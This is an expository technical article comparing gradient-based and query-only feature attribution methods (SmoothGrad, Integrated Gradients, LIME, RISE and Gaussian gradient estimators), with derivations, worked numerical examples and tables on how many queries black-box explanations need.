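# Gradient-based and query-only explanations of model decisions: when access to outputs is enough

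## What do gradient-based and query-only explanations each need, and what do they produce?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by assigning each part of the input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table, a number for how much it contributed to that output. Developers use these numbers to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. Methods for computing them fall into two broad groups. White-box methods use the model's internals, mostly its gradients, which are the rates at which the output changes as each input feature changes. Query-only methods, also called black-box methods, submit altered inputs to the model and use only the outputs it returns. Each altered input and its output count as one query.

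Anyone with a model's weights can compute gradients quickly. The question for everyone else, who can only query the model, is how much of the same information they can recover and how many queries that takes.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) examines a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, predicted a cow. Separate attribution maps for the labels "sheep" and "cow" showed that the classifier had recognised only the white sheep and had taken the black one for a cow, possibly because its training data held few black sheep. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates an explanation for tabular data with a patient record. Sneezing and headache count towards the model's prediction of flu, and "no fatigue" counts against it. A doctor who sees those weights can compare them with her own knowledge before acting on the prediction.

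In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the output $f(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image, or a vector of zeros in place of each word's numerical representation. They include it because people also assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

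### Gradients and saturation

The gradient of the output with respect to the input is the list of partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes as feature $i$ changes slightly and the others are held fixed. Anyone with access to the weights can compute the entire list with one forward and one backward pass through the network, even for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 input values.

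A slope at one point can mislead, though. Take a model with a single input and a sigmoid output,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad f'(x) = f(x)\,(1-f(x)).$$

The slope of a sigmoid is 0.25 at $x = 0$. At $x = 6$, the output is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025, so the gradient makes $x$ look nearly irrelevant even though $x$ alone determines the output. This is called saturation, and it happens because the function has flattened out around the input. Cai and Wunder (2024) use a sigmoid in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* to show that gradients estimated from queries have the same problem, so it isn't specific to white-box access. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Saliency Strikes Back* that gradients often vanish when the score is close to its maximum, which is where a model's predictions are most confident.

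### SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

Raw gradient maps of images also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, traced the slope for one pixel along a line so short that its two end images look identical to a person. The classifier was right all the way along, yet the partial derivatives changed considerably. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

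$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. The maps looked clearest when the noise was 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and they changed little beyond about 50 copies. The researchers judged this by eye because they had no ground truth.

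Many implementations average the absolute values of the gradients instead of the signed gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) prints the formula with absolute values but also shows why the signs matter. The signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the mean of $f$ over the noise, while the absolute version is not the gradient of any such model. This is useful to someone who has access only to outputs, because they can estimate that mean with queries.

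SmoothGrad does little about saturation as long as the noise stays small. On the sigmoid at $x = 6$, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the average slope only to about 0.004. Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, goes further afield. It averages gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

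When the input to a sigmoid rises from a baseline of $-6$ to $6$, the output rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975, a difference of 0.995. Multiplying the slope at the input by the distance of 12 gives only 0.03. But the mean of six slopes, taken at $-5, -3, -1, 1, 3$ and $5$, is 0.0828, and multiplying that by 12 gives 0.994. For real networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient calls.

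The values 0.994 and 0.995 nearly agree because of completeness, the general property that the attributions sum to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, $\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$. Completeness matters most when someone uses the output as a quantity. For example, if a model sets an insurance premium at 900 for one customer and 600 for the baseline customer, the first customer's attributions sum to exactly 300.

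Integrated Gradients attributions depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature receives half the credit. From $(1, 0)$, the second feature receives all of it, because only that feature has changed. Each attribution is correct for its baseline. Because the method multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel in an image always receives zero when the baseline is black. The map for a black ball on a white background can therefore never highlight the ball, an objection that Smilkov and colleagues raise against multiplying by pixel values.

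If two networks give identical outputs for every input, Integrated Gradients gives them identical attributions even if their weights differ, because their gradients with respect to the input are also identical. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance. The attributions depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, so enough queries could in principle determine them. This is not true of every white-box method. Grad-CAM, for example, combines the activations of a network's last convolutional layer with the gradients at that layer, and queries return neither.

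### LIME and RISE

Query-only methods that make no attempt at a gradient are older than those that estimate one from outputs. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, builds a simple model of the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input:

1. Split the input into components a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the superpixels of an image (contiguous patches of similar pixels).
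2. Switch off a random selection of components, by dropping words or greying out superpixels, and query the model with the result. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Weight each altered input $z$ by its closeness to the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the on-off patterns $z'$ by minimising $\sum \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, with at most $K$ non-zero weights. Those weights are the attributions.

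The components limit what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. No set of patches explains this label, because no patch is responsible for it. Cai and Wunder add that superpixels divide an image along its edges, which are among the features that image classifiers use.

Coarse patches can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students, of whom 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the pictures may explain part of the change, but hardly all of it.

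RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, is for images and does without superpixels:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each on or off with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the image with smooth interpolation, and crop it at a random offset. The result is a soft mask with values between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, query the model and record its score for the class in question.
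4. After $N$ masks, average them with the scores as weights.

For pixel $\lambda$ of image $I$ with masks $M_k$, the attribution is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{k=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Petsiuk and colleagues start from small grids for two reasons. Switching single pixels on and off can disturb a classifier out of all proportion to what has changed in the picture, and the number of possible masks would be astronomically large.

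The sum estimates the average score over the masks that leave the pixel visible. A pixel with no influence therefore receives the overall average score, whereas Integrated Gradients would give it zero. A RISE map ranks the regions of an image, but its values are not shares of the output.

| Method | Needs | Work for one explanation, in published experiments | Produces | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
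| SmoothGrad | gradients | about 50 gradients | a signed slope per feature | no |
| Integrated Gradients | gradients and a baseline | 20 to 300 gradients | a signed contribution per feature | yes |
| LIME | outputs | 1,000 to 15,000 queries | signed weights for a few components | not in general |
| RISE | outputs | 4,000 to 8,000 queries | a map of non-negative values | no |

### Four levels of access

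A user who has the weights can run every method in the table. The other three access levels count as black-box, but they differ a good deal in what they permit.

Many classifiers return a score for every class. LIME, RISE and the formulas that estimate gradients from outputs were designed for such scores. The precision of the scores matters. In the sigmoid example, a user who receives the probability 0.9975 can take the logarithm of the odds and recover roughly 6, a quantity that does not saturate. If the service rounds the probability to 1.00, the user cannot recover this quantity.

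Some services return only the top label. Small changes to the input then almost always leave the label unchanged, so the estimated slope is zero. Larger changes are still informative. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for this case by letting LIME fit either a probability or a yes-or-no indicator. RISE would also work with labels alone. Its average for a pixel would be the share of masks showing that pixel that left the label unchanged. However, each answer carries at most one bit about the class, so both methods should need more answers than they would with probabilities.

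When a model returns only generated text, the user has to construct a number to attribute, for example by running each altered prompt several times and counting how often a particular answer recurs. A text generator that also returns its word probabilities can be treated as a model that returns scores. Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to an image-captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the score, and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in one caption.

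Cai and Wunder say model internals are withheld because of "safety and security concerns" but do not elaborate. One plausible concern is that gradients could help people attack the model. Gradients point to the pixels that most affect a prediction, and Smilkov and colleagues note that earlier work used the few pixels with exceptionally high gradients to create adversarial examples, images that fool a classifier through changes no person would notice. Another plausible concern is commercial, since computing gradients on one's own machine requires the weights, and anyone with the weights can run a copy of the model. An owner could keep the weights private and provide gradients through an interface, but people could still use those gradients to create adversarial examples.

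Access to a model's internals does not always help a gradient method. A tree ensemble, for example, combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs by thresholds. Suppose a tree returns a flu probability of 0.8 above a temperature of 38 degrees and 0.2 below. For a patient at 39.2 degrees, the slope is exactly zero, but querying the tree at 37 degrees shows that the probability drops by 0.6. Ribeiro and colleagues explained predictions of 1,000-tree forests in under three seconds each on a laptop, using 5,000 queries per prediction. Access to the trees is still useful, because an algorithm can use their structure to compute exact Shapley values (a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders of adding features) without gradients.

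### Two scores, and two meanings of "as good as"

To compare methods, researchers commonly remove features in order of attribution and watch the output. Cai and Wunder use the deletion score, also known by the abbreviation AOPC. If $x^{(i)}$ is the input with its $i$ highest-attributed features replaced by baseline values, and $l$ is the number of removal steps, then

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(1 - \frac{f(x^{(i)})}{f(x)}\right).$$

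A high value means that the output fell early, as it should if the top-ranked features matter most.

Petsiuk and colleagues draw two curves instead. The deletion curve plots the output that remains as features disappear, and the insertion curve plots the output as features return to a baseline in the same order. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the area $D$ under the deletion curve from the area $I$ under the insertion curve and call the result faithfulness:

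$$F = I - D.$$

Confusingly, a good attribution has a small deletion area and a large deletion score.

Suppose a model adds up five features that contribute 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.02 to a baseline output of 0, and an attribution ranks them correctly.

| Features removed or added | Output during deletion | Output during insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
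| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The deletion score is the average of the five relative drops, 0.81. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.636 under the insertion curve and 0.264 under the deletion curve, so the insertion-minus-deletion score is 0.372. Swapping the top two features in the attribution's ranking lowers the deletion score to 0.77 and the insertion-minus-deletion score to 0.312. Reversing the whole ranking lowers them to 0.39 and $-0.372$. Halving all the model's outputs would halve the insertion-minus-deletion score but leave the deletion score unchanged, because the deletion score divides by $f(x)$.

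Both scores require only queries and depend only on the order of the features. An attribution of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 therefore scores the same as the true contributions, even though it adds up to 15 and the output is 0.90. Researchers disagree about whether such scores measure the quality of an explanation at all.

A query-only explanation can therefore be "as good as" a gradient-based one, in the words of Cai and Wunder's title, in two ways. It can reproduce the gradient-based attribution feature by feature, or it can do as well on a test such as deletion. Cai and Wunder argue for both, citing maps that resemble those of Integrated Gradients and similar deletion scores. Identical attributions get equal scores because they rank the features in the same order, but attributions with equal scores can still differ widely. RISE, for example, doesn't approximate a gradient, yet Petsiuk and colleagues'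 results on ResNet50 work out to an insertion-minus-deletion score of 0.62 for RISE and 0.55 for Grad-CAM. A good ranking is enough for someone checking whether a classifier relies on the snow behind a wolf, but an insurer who has to itemise a premium needs the size of each feature's contribution.

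## How can a gradient be estimated from queries alone?

A derivative is the limit of a ratio of differences, so the most direct way to get one from outputs is to change a feature slightly and query the model again. For feature $i$ and a small step $h$, the forward difference and the central difference are

$$\frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

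where $e_i$ is a vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$, where the slope is 2. A step of 0.5 gives 2.5 by the forward difference and exactly 2 by the central one, because the curvature raises both outer outputs equally and cancels in the subtraction.

For $p$ features, forward differences need $p + 1$ queries and central differences need $2p$, so a 224 by 224 colour image would take at least 150,529 queries. Small steps also require precise outputs. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 at $x = 0$, 0.5025 at $x = 0.01$ and 0.4975 at $x = -0.01$. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 0.50 for all three, so the estimated slope at $x = 0$ is zero.

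### The Gaussian estimator

The alternative is to change all features at once, at random. Let $\varepsilon$ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, and define the smoothed function $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)]$, the average output over noisy copies of $x$. Its gradient follows in four steps:

1. Write $z = x + \varepsilon$ for the noisy input and $\varphi(z - x)$ for its probability density, which is proportional to $\exp(-\|z - x\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$. Then $f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,\varphi(z - x)\,dz$.
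2. The point $x$ now appears only in the density. Differentiating under the integral gives $\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,\nabla_x \varphi(z - x)\,dz$.
3. The gradient of a density is the density times the gradient of its logarithm. For the Gaussian, $\nabla_x \varphi(z - x) = \varphi(z - x)\,(z - x)/\sigma^2$.
4. The integral is therefore an average over the noise again:

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]}{\sigma^2} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x + \varepsilon_k)\,\varepsilon_k .$$

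Step 3 is the log-likelihood trick, and the result is often called the likelihood-ratio estimator. The right-hand side contains only the model's outputs and the noise, which the user generated. If the output tends to be high when the noise in feature $i$ is positive, entry $i$ of the estimate is positive. Every query contributes to every entry, but the estimate is noisy and gets noisier as the number of features grows.

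Similar estimators were already common in black-box optimisation, which aims to improve an input or a set of parameters without derivatives. Cai and Wunder use one to explain model decisions, as do Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*.

The derivation asks little of the model. Step 2 is valid as long as $f$ does not grow so fast that the averages diverge, and a probability between 0 and 1 cannot grow at all. The model does not need a derivative, because the differentiation acts on the Gaussian density, which is smooth. (Cai and Wunder assume that both the function and the density are continuously differentiable, which is more than the formula needs.)

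The output of the decision tree for flu jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at 38 degrees and has a slope of zero for the patient at 39.2. With noise of one degree, the smoothed output is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the chance that the noisy temperature exceeds 38. The smoothed output has a slope of about 0.117 per degree at 39.2, and the estimator converges to this slope.

### Mirrored sampling

Single queries give poor estimates. Take $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ again, with $\sigma = 0.5$:

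- Noise of $+0.5$ gives an output of 2.25 and an estimate of $2.25 \times 0.5 / 0.25 = 4.5$.
- Noise of $-0.5$ gives an output of 0.25 and an estimate of $0.25 \times (-0.5) / 0.25 = -0.5$.

Neither estimate is close to 2, but their average is exactly 2. Expanding $f(1 + \varepsilon) = 1 + 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$ and multiplying by $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$ shows why. The constant 1 contributes $+2$ to one estimate and $-2$ to the other, and the curvature contributes $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, so both cancel in the average. The slope contributes 2 to each estimate.

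Mirrored sampling, which Cai and Wunder adopt from work on evolution strategies, uses this cancellation. For every noise vector the user also queries its negative, and the pair yields

$$\frac{f(x + \varepsilon) - f(x - \varepsilon)}{2\sigma^2}\,\varepsilon .$$

This is a central difference along a random direction instead of along one feature. Mirroring helps most when the output is large compared with its changes. Adding 10 to the function does not change its slope, but the two single-query estimates become 24.5 and $-20.5$. Across random draws of the noise, the average of two independent estimates then has a standard deviation of about 17, while the average of a mirrored pair still has one of 2.8.

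A standard deviation of 2.8 is still large for a slope of 2. The example gave exactly the right slope because the noise happened to equal $\sigma$. A pair at $\pm 0.25$ gives an estimate of 0.5, and a pair at $\pm 1$ gives 8. Mirroring removes the errors caused by the constant and the curvature, but the error from the varying size of the noise remains, and only more queries can average it out.

### The slope of a smoothed function

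Even with unlimited queries, the estimator returns the gradient of $f_\sigma$, not $f$. The two gradients agree for $x^2$, but for $x^3$ at $x = 1$ the true slope is 3, while the estimator with $\sigma = 0.5$ converges to $3 + 3\sigma^2 = 3.75$. Zhang and colleagues note that this bias vanishes as $\sigma$ approaches zero. However, because the estimator divides by $\sigma^2$, a smaller $\sigma$ magnifies any rounding in the outputs, just as a tiny step does in a finite difference.

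Whether 3.75 is an error depends on what the user wants. For SmoothGrad it is the right answer, because the average of the slope $3(1 + \varepsilon)^2$ over the noise is also 3.75. In general,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]}{\sigma^2} = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)],$$

an identity that statisticians call Stein's lemma. Zhang and colleagues prove it by integration by parts, assuming that the model's output times the noise density goes to zero far from the input. So someone with query access can estimate the signed version of SmoothGrad without bias.

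The identity also requires a model without jumps, such as a network built from the usual continuous activation functions. Zhang and colleagues require the model to be differentiable almost everywhere, and the flu tree meets this condition because its only exception is the point at 38 degrees. But the tree's gradient is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns 0 while the query formula returns 0.117. The results differ because integration by parts leaves out the jump.

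### SmoothGrad and C-LIME

A version of LIME has the same target. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, define C-LIME for continuous features such as a company's net profit. It draws inputs $a$ from a Gaussian centred on $x$, queries the model at each and fits a linear model by ordinary least squares. Unlike standard LIME, it does not weight the samples by distance, since the Gaussian already keeps most of them near $x$, and it does not limit the number of non-zero weights. Their theorem is that, if SmoothGrad draws from the same Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the two methods have the same expected output:

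$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x) = \text{C-LIME}(x) = \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a)).$$

When the noise is independent across features and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ for each, the entry for feature $i$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))/\sigma^2$. With a single feature, this is the slope of the regression line. The Gaussian estimator has the same target, because the noise has mean zero, which makes $\mathbb{E}[f(x + \varepsilon)\,\varepsilon]$ equal to the covariance.

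The proof uses Stein's lemma for SmoothGrad. For C-LIME, it minimises the expected squared error $\mathbb{E}[(w^\top a + b - f(a))^2]$ by setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero, which gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$. The C-LIME half holds for functions with jumps, but the SmoothGrad half does not. Such functions can still meet the lemma's conditions as Agarwal and colleagues state them, which require only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite mean. On the flu tree, SmoothGrad would miss the effect of temperature that C-LIME would find.

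Equality in expectation leaves open how many samples each method needs. For an error of at most $t$ with probability $1 - \delta$, Agarwal and colleagues show that SmoothGrad needs on the order of $(G/t)^2 \ln(p/\delta)$ gradients, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradient. For C-LIME, with outputs between $-1$ and 1, their bound is on the order of

$$\frac{p \,\ln(p/\delta)}{\min\!\big(t\sigma^2,\; t\sigma^3/\|x\|,\; \|x\|,\; 1/\sigma^2\big)^2}$$

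queries. The terms in $\|x\|$ are probably a by-product of the proof, because shifting the input and all samples together does not change the slopes of a line fitted with an intercept. Even without those terms, and with the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound asks for about 8,600 queries for 15 features, $\sigma = 1$, an error of 0.1 and 95 percent probability.

In their experiments, far fewer samples were enough. They trained small neural networks on a simulated dataset with two features, on records of 10,503 Polish companies (15 features, predicting bankruptcy) and on 12,330 online shopping sessions (11 features, predicting a purchase). With $\sigma = 1$, the average distance between the SmoothGrad and C-LIME explanations levelled off near zero by about 100 samples on all three datasets. SmoothGrad converged faster and changed less between neighbouring inputs. Less noise sped up convergence,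 although the bound predicts that very small noise slows it. A bankruptcy model with 86 percent accuracy needed more samples than one with 96 percent. These were smooth networks with at most 15 inputs, so the figure of 100 doesn't carry over to images.

### The same target, different errors

A linear function shows how the estimates differ at finite sample sizes. Take $f(x) = 2x + 1$ at $x = 1$, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and noise samples of 0.3 and $-0.1$. The outputs are 3.6 and 2.8, and a line through the two points has a slope of exactly 2. The Gaussian estimator gives $(3.6 \times 0.3 - 2.8 \times 0.1)/(2 \times 0.25) = 1.6$. Mirroring the noise does not remove the error, since the pair at $\pm 0.3$ gives 0.72.

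Least squares divides by the spread of the noise actually drawn, while the Gaussian estimator divides by $\sigma^2$, the spread expected over many draws. On an exactly linear function of $p$ features, a least-squares fit with an intercept is exact after $p + 1$ queries, provided none is redundant, whereas the Gaussian estimator is exact only by chance. SmoothGrad needs just one gradient to be exact on such a function.

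This is a reason to use C-LIME when there are a few dozen features and the model is nearly linear around the input. For a full-resolution image, $p + 1$ is again 150,529, and with fewer queries, many different linear models fit the outputs equally well. The Gaussian estimator, by contrast, gives an unbiased but noisy estimate after any number of queries.

### Standard LIME has a different target

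The theorem does not cover the version of LIME that most people use on images, which switches superpixels on and off. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, describe eight attribution methods as linear approximations of the model that differ only in the neighbourhood they sample and the error they minimise. C-LIME and SmoothGrad both sample a Gaussian neighbourhood, but C-LIME matches the model's outputs while SmoothGrad matches its gradients. Standard LIME matches outputs over on-off masks, and a gradient with respect to an on-off switch does not exist. Han and colleagues also prove that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other, unless the model is linear. Whether LIME or SmoothGrad is more accurate therefore depends on the neighbourhood.

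LIME's masks also produce samples far from the input. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found that the distance between an ImageNet photograph and its samples is typically about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, as expected when half the picture is missing.

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what LIME converges to as the number of masks grows. The general formula is long, but it becomes simple when the distance weighting is so wide that all masks count equally. The attribution of superpixel $j$ is then

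$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ on}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big),$$

which equals the average output with the superpixel on minus the average output with it off. RISE estimates the first of these averages. With the same superpixel masks, the two methods would therefore rank the superpixels identically in this limit.

For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, the result holds at any width. LIME's attribution for a superpixel is the sum of $\lambda_u (x_u - x'_u)$ over its pixels, where $x'$ is the replacement image. C-LIME and SmoothGrad would return the slopes $\lambda_u$. In one of Garreau and Mardaoui's tests on a handwritten digit, LIME gave zero to a patch where the model had large coefficients, because the patch and its replacement were both black. Integrated Gradients also gives zero in this case, since on a linear model LIME converges to the Integrated Gradients attributions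 summed over each superpixel.

They also solve the case of a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a shape is lit. If the shape spans $m$ superpixels, missing superpixels are replaced with black, and the weighting is wide, each of the $m$ superpixels receives an attribution of about $1/2^{m-1}$. Two superpixels get 0.5 each, which adds up to 1, but four get 0.125 each, which adds up to only 0.5, although removing any one of the four turns the detector off. *GRALIS* (2026), which places LIME and Integrated Gradients in one algebraic framework, states more generally that LIME satisfies completeness only when the linear fit leaves no error. Garreau and Mardaoui found that the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, but *GRALIS* adds that this fails once LIME selects a limited number of features, because the selection depends on the model.

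Real networks are not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui measured how closely LIME still agrees with Integrated Gradients on them. They compared the superpixels with the highest attributions under each method, using 1,000 images per network, 1,000 queries per LIME explanation and 20 gradients per Integrated Gradients explanation. The Jaccard index in the table is the number of superpixels in both top sets divided by the number in at least one.

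| Images | Network | Jaccard index, top 5 | Jaccard index, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels) | 1 layer | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 layers | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 layers | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| ImageNet challenge | MobileNetV2 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet challenge | DenseNet121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet challenge | InceptionV3 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

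An index of 0.35 means that two or three of the top five superpixels are typically the same. Random choice among 60 superpixels would give 0.05. Even where the lists overlapped, the attribution values differed considerably. For random forests, whose gradient is zero, the connection disappears.

### How stable is LIME in practice?

Some of that disagreement may come from LIME's randomness. Tan and colleagues ran LIME on the same ImageNet photographs with different random seeds. At the default width of 0.25, the top 20 superpixels from two runs had a Jaccard index of only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 queries per run. If two LIME runs overlap this little, an index of 0.35 between LIME and Integrated Gradients is hard to attribute to a difference between the methods.

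Tan and colleagues attribute the problem to the distance weighting. Their formula gives a mask that turns off 10 of 20 superpixels a weight of about $10^{-70}$, so nearly all queries have almost no effect on the fit, and the penalty on large coefficients shrinks the explanation towards zero. But Garreau and Mardaoui give a different formula for the default weighting, based on the cosine distance between masks. With the same nominal width, it gives such a mask a weight of about 0.50. Whether Tan and colleagues' explanation holds therefore depends on which formula the software uses.

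The proposed remedy has a related problem. Tan and colleagues draw masks in proportion to their weight instead of weighting them afterwards, and report stable explanations from 200 to 400 queries. Taken literally, their formula at a width of 0.25 switches a given superpixel off about once in nine million draws. Almost every query would be the unaltered image, so explanations would agree across seeds without containing any information about the model. Their variant with Gaussian noise, which has the same target as SmoothGrad, was also stable at 200 to 400 queries and does not have this problem.

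Explanations can be unstable for tabular data as well as images. *ECSEL* (2026) reports that LIME's feature rankings from five random seeds had an average correlation of 0.785 for an input to a small neural network trained on tabular data. The network's predicted probability for that input was near 0.50.

More queries cannot fix every error, because a least-squares fit does not have to pass through the prediction it explains. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$, the line that C-LIME converges to has the correct slope of 2, but its value at $x = 1$ is 1.25 instead of 1, because it equals the average output over the noise. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measures this gap for standard LIME and compares LIME's fit with that of linear explanations found by mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. LIME appeared to fit the model better over the neighbourhood,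 but where its advantage was largest, it missed the prediction being explained by close to 1.0 or more, which is the entire output range of a model that predicts a probability.

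## How many queries does it take?

For a linear function, an exact formula shows how the Gaussian estimator's error grows with the number of features. This formula is a useful starting point for real models.

### The error on a linear function

Take $f(x) = g^\top x + b$, whose gradient $g$ has $p$ entries, and write the noise as $\varepsilon = \sigma u$, where every entry of $u$ is standard normal. Both $b$ and $\sigma$ cancel in a mirrored pair, so one pair gives the estimate $(g^\top u)\,u$. Its error follows in three steps:

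1. The mean of the estimate is $g$, because $\mathbb{E}[u_i u_j]$ is 1 for $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.
2. Rotate the axes so that $g$ points along the first one. The expected squared length is then $\|g\|^2\,\mathbb{E}[u_1^2(u_1^2 + \dots + u_p^2)]$. The first term contributes $\mathbb{E}[u_1^4] = 3$ and the other $p - 1$ terms contribute 1 each, which makes $(p + 2)\|g\|^2$.
3. Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves $(p+1)\|g\|^2$, and averaging $n$ independent pairs divides this by $n$:

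$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g - g\|^2}{\|g\|^2} = \frac{p+1}{n}.$$

With 2,500 pairs, or 5,000 queries, the relative squared error is 0.31 for a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale digit, which has 784 values, and 107 for a 299 by 299 colour image, which has 268,203. A map of zeros would have an error of 1. If all entries of the colour image's gradient had the same size, the typical error in each would be about ten times the entry itself.

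Reducing the error for the colour image to 0.1 would take about 2.7 million pairs. A backward pass computes all 268,203 derivatives at once, using as much computation as a few forward passes. It applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input, reusing the intermediate results for every input value.

Choosing random directions at right angles to each other would hardly help. With $n$ such directions, the error falls to $p/n - 1$, which is zero after $p$ pairs but still 106 after 2,500. Each pair measures the slope in only one direction, so 2,500 pairs capture on average only 0.9 percent of the squared length of a gradient with 268,203 entries. To do better with the same number of queries, a method has to assume something about the gradient.

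The same penalty appears in black-box optimisation, also called zeroth-order optimisation. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) analyses convex functions of $d$ variables observed through random samples. To come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, an algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps with gradients, $d/\epsilon^2$ with two function values per step, and at least $d^2/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case with a single noisy value per step. An earlier analysis by Yurii Nesterov, later published with Vladimir Spokoiny, guaranteed only an error proportional to $d/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ steps with two values each. Duchi and colleagues lowered this to $\sqrt{d/k}$ and proved that no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

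The functions in that proof are linear, so the difficulty does not come from curvature. Averaging about $d$ comparisons per step restores the speed of a gradient method. An optimiser can also use poor estimates, because their errors partly cancel over many steps, but an explanation concerns one input, so all the averaging has to be done at that input.

### What the formula leaves out

Real networks are not linear, and Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this by comparing estimated gradients with exact ones on ImageNet photographs. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. For a linear function, the similarity should be roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + (p+1)/n}$. The table compares this prediction for a 224 by 224 colour image with their measurements. Zhang and colleagues did not mirror the noise, so $n$ counts single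 queries, and the prediction leaves out the extra error from the constant part of the output.

| Noisy copies | Predicted similarity, linear function | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

The prediction holds at 100 and 1,000 copies but is far too optimistic for larger numbers. The most likely reason is the bias from smoothing, which more queries do not remove.

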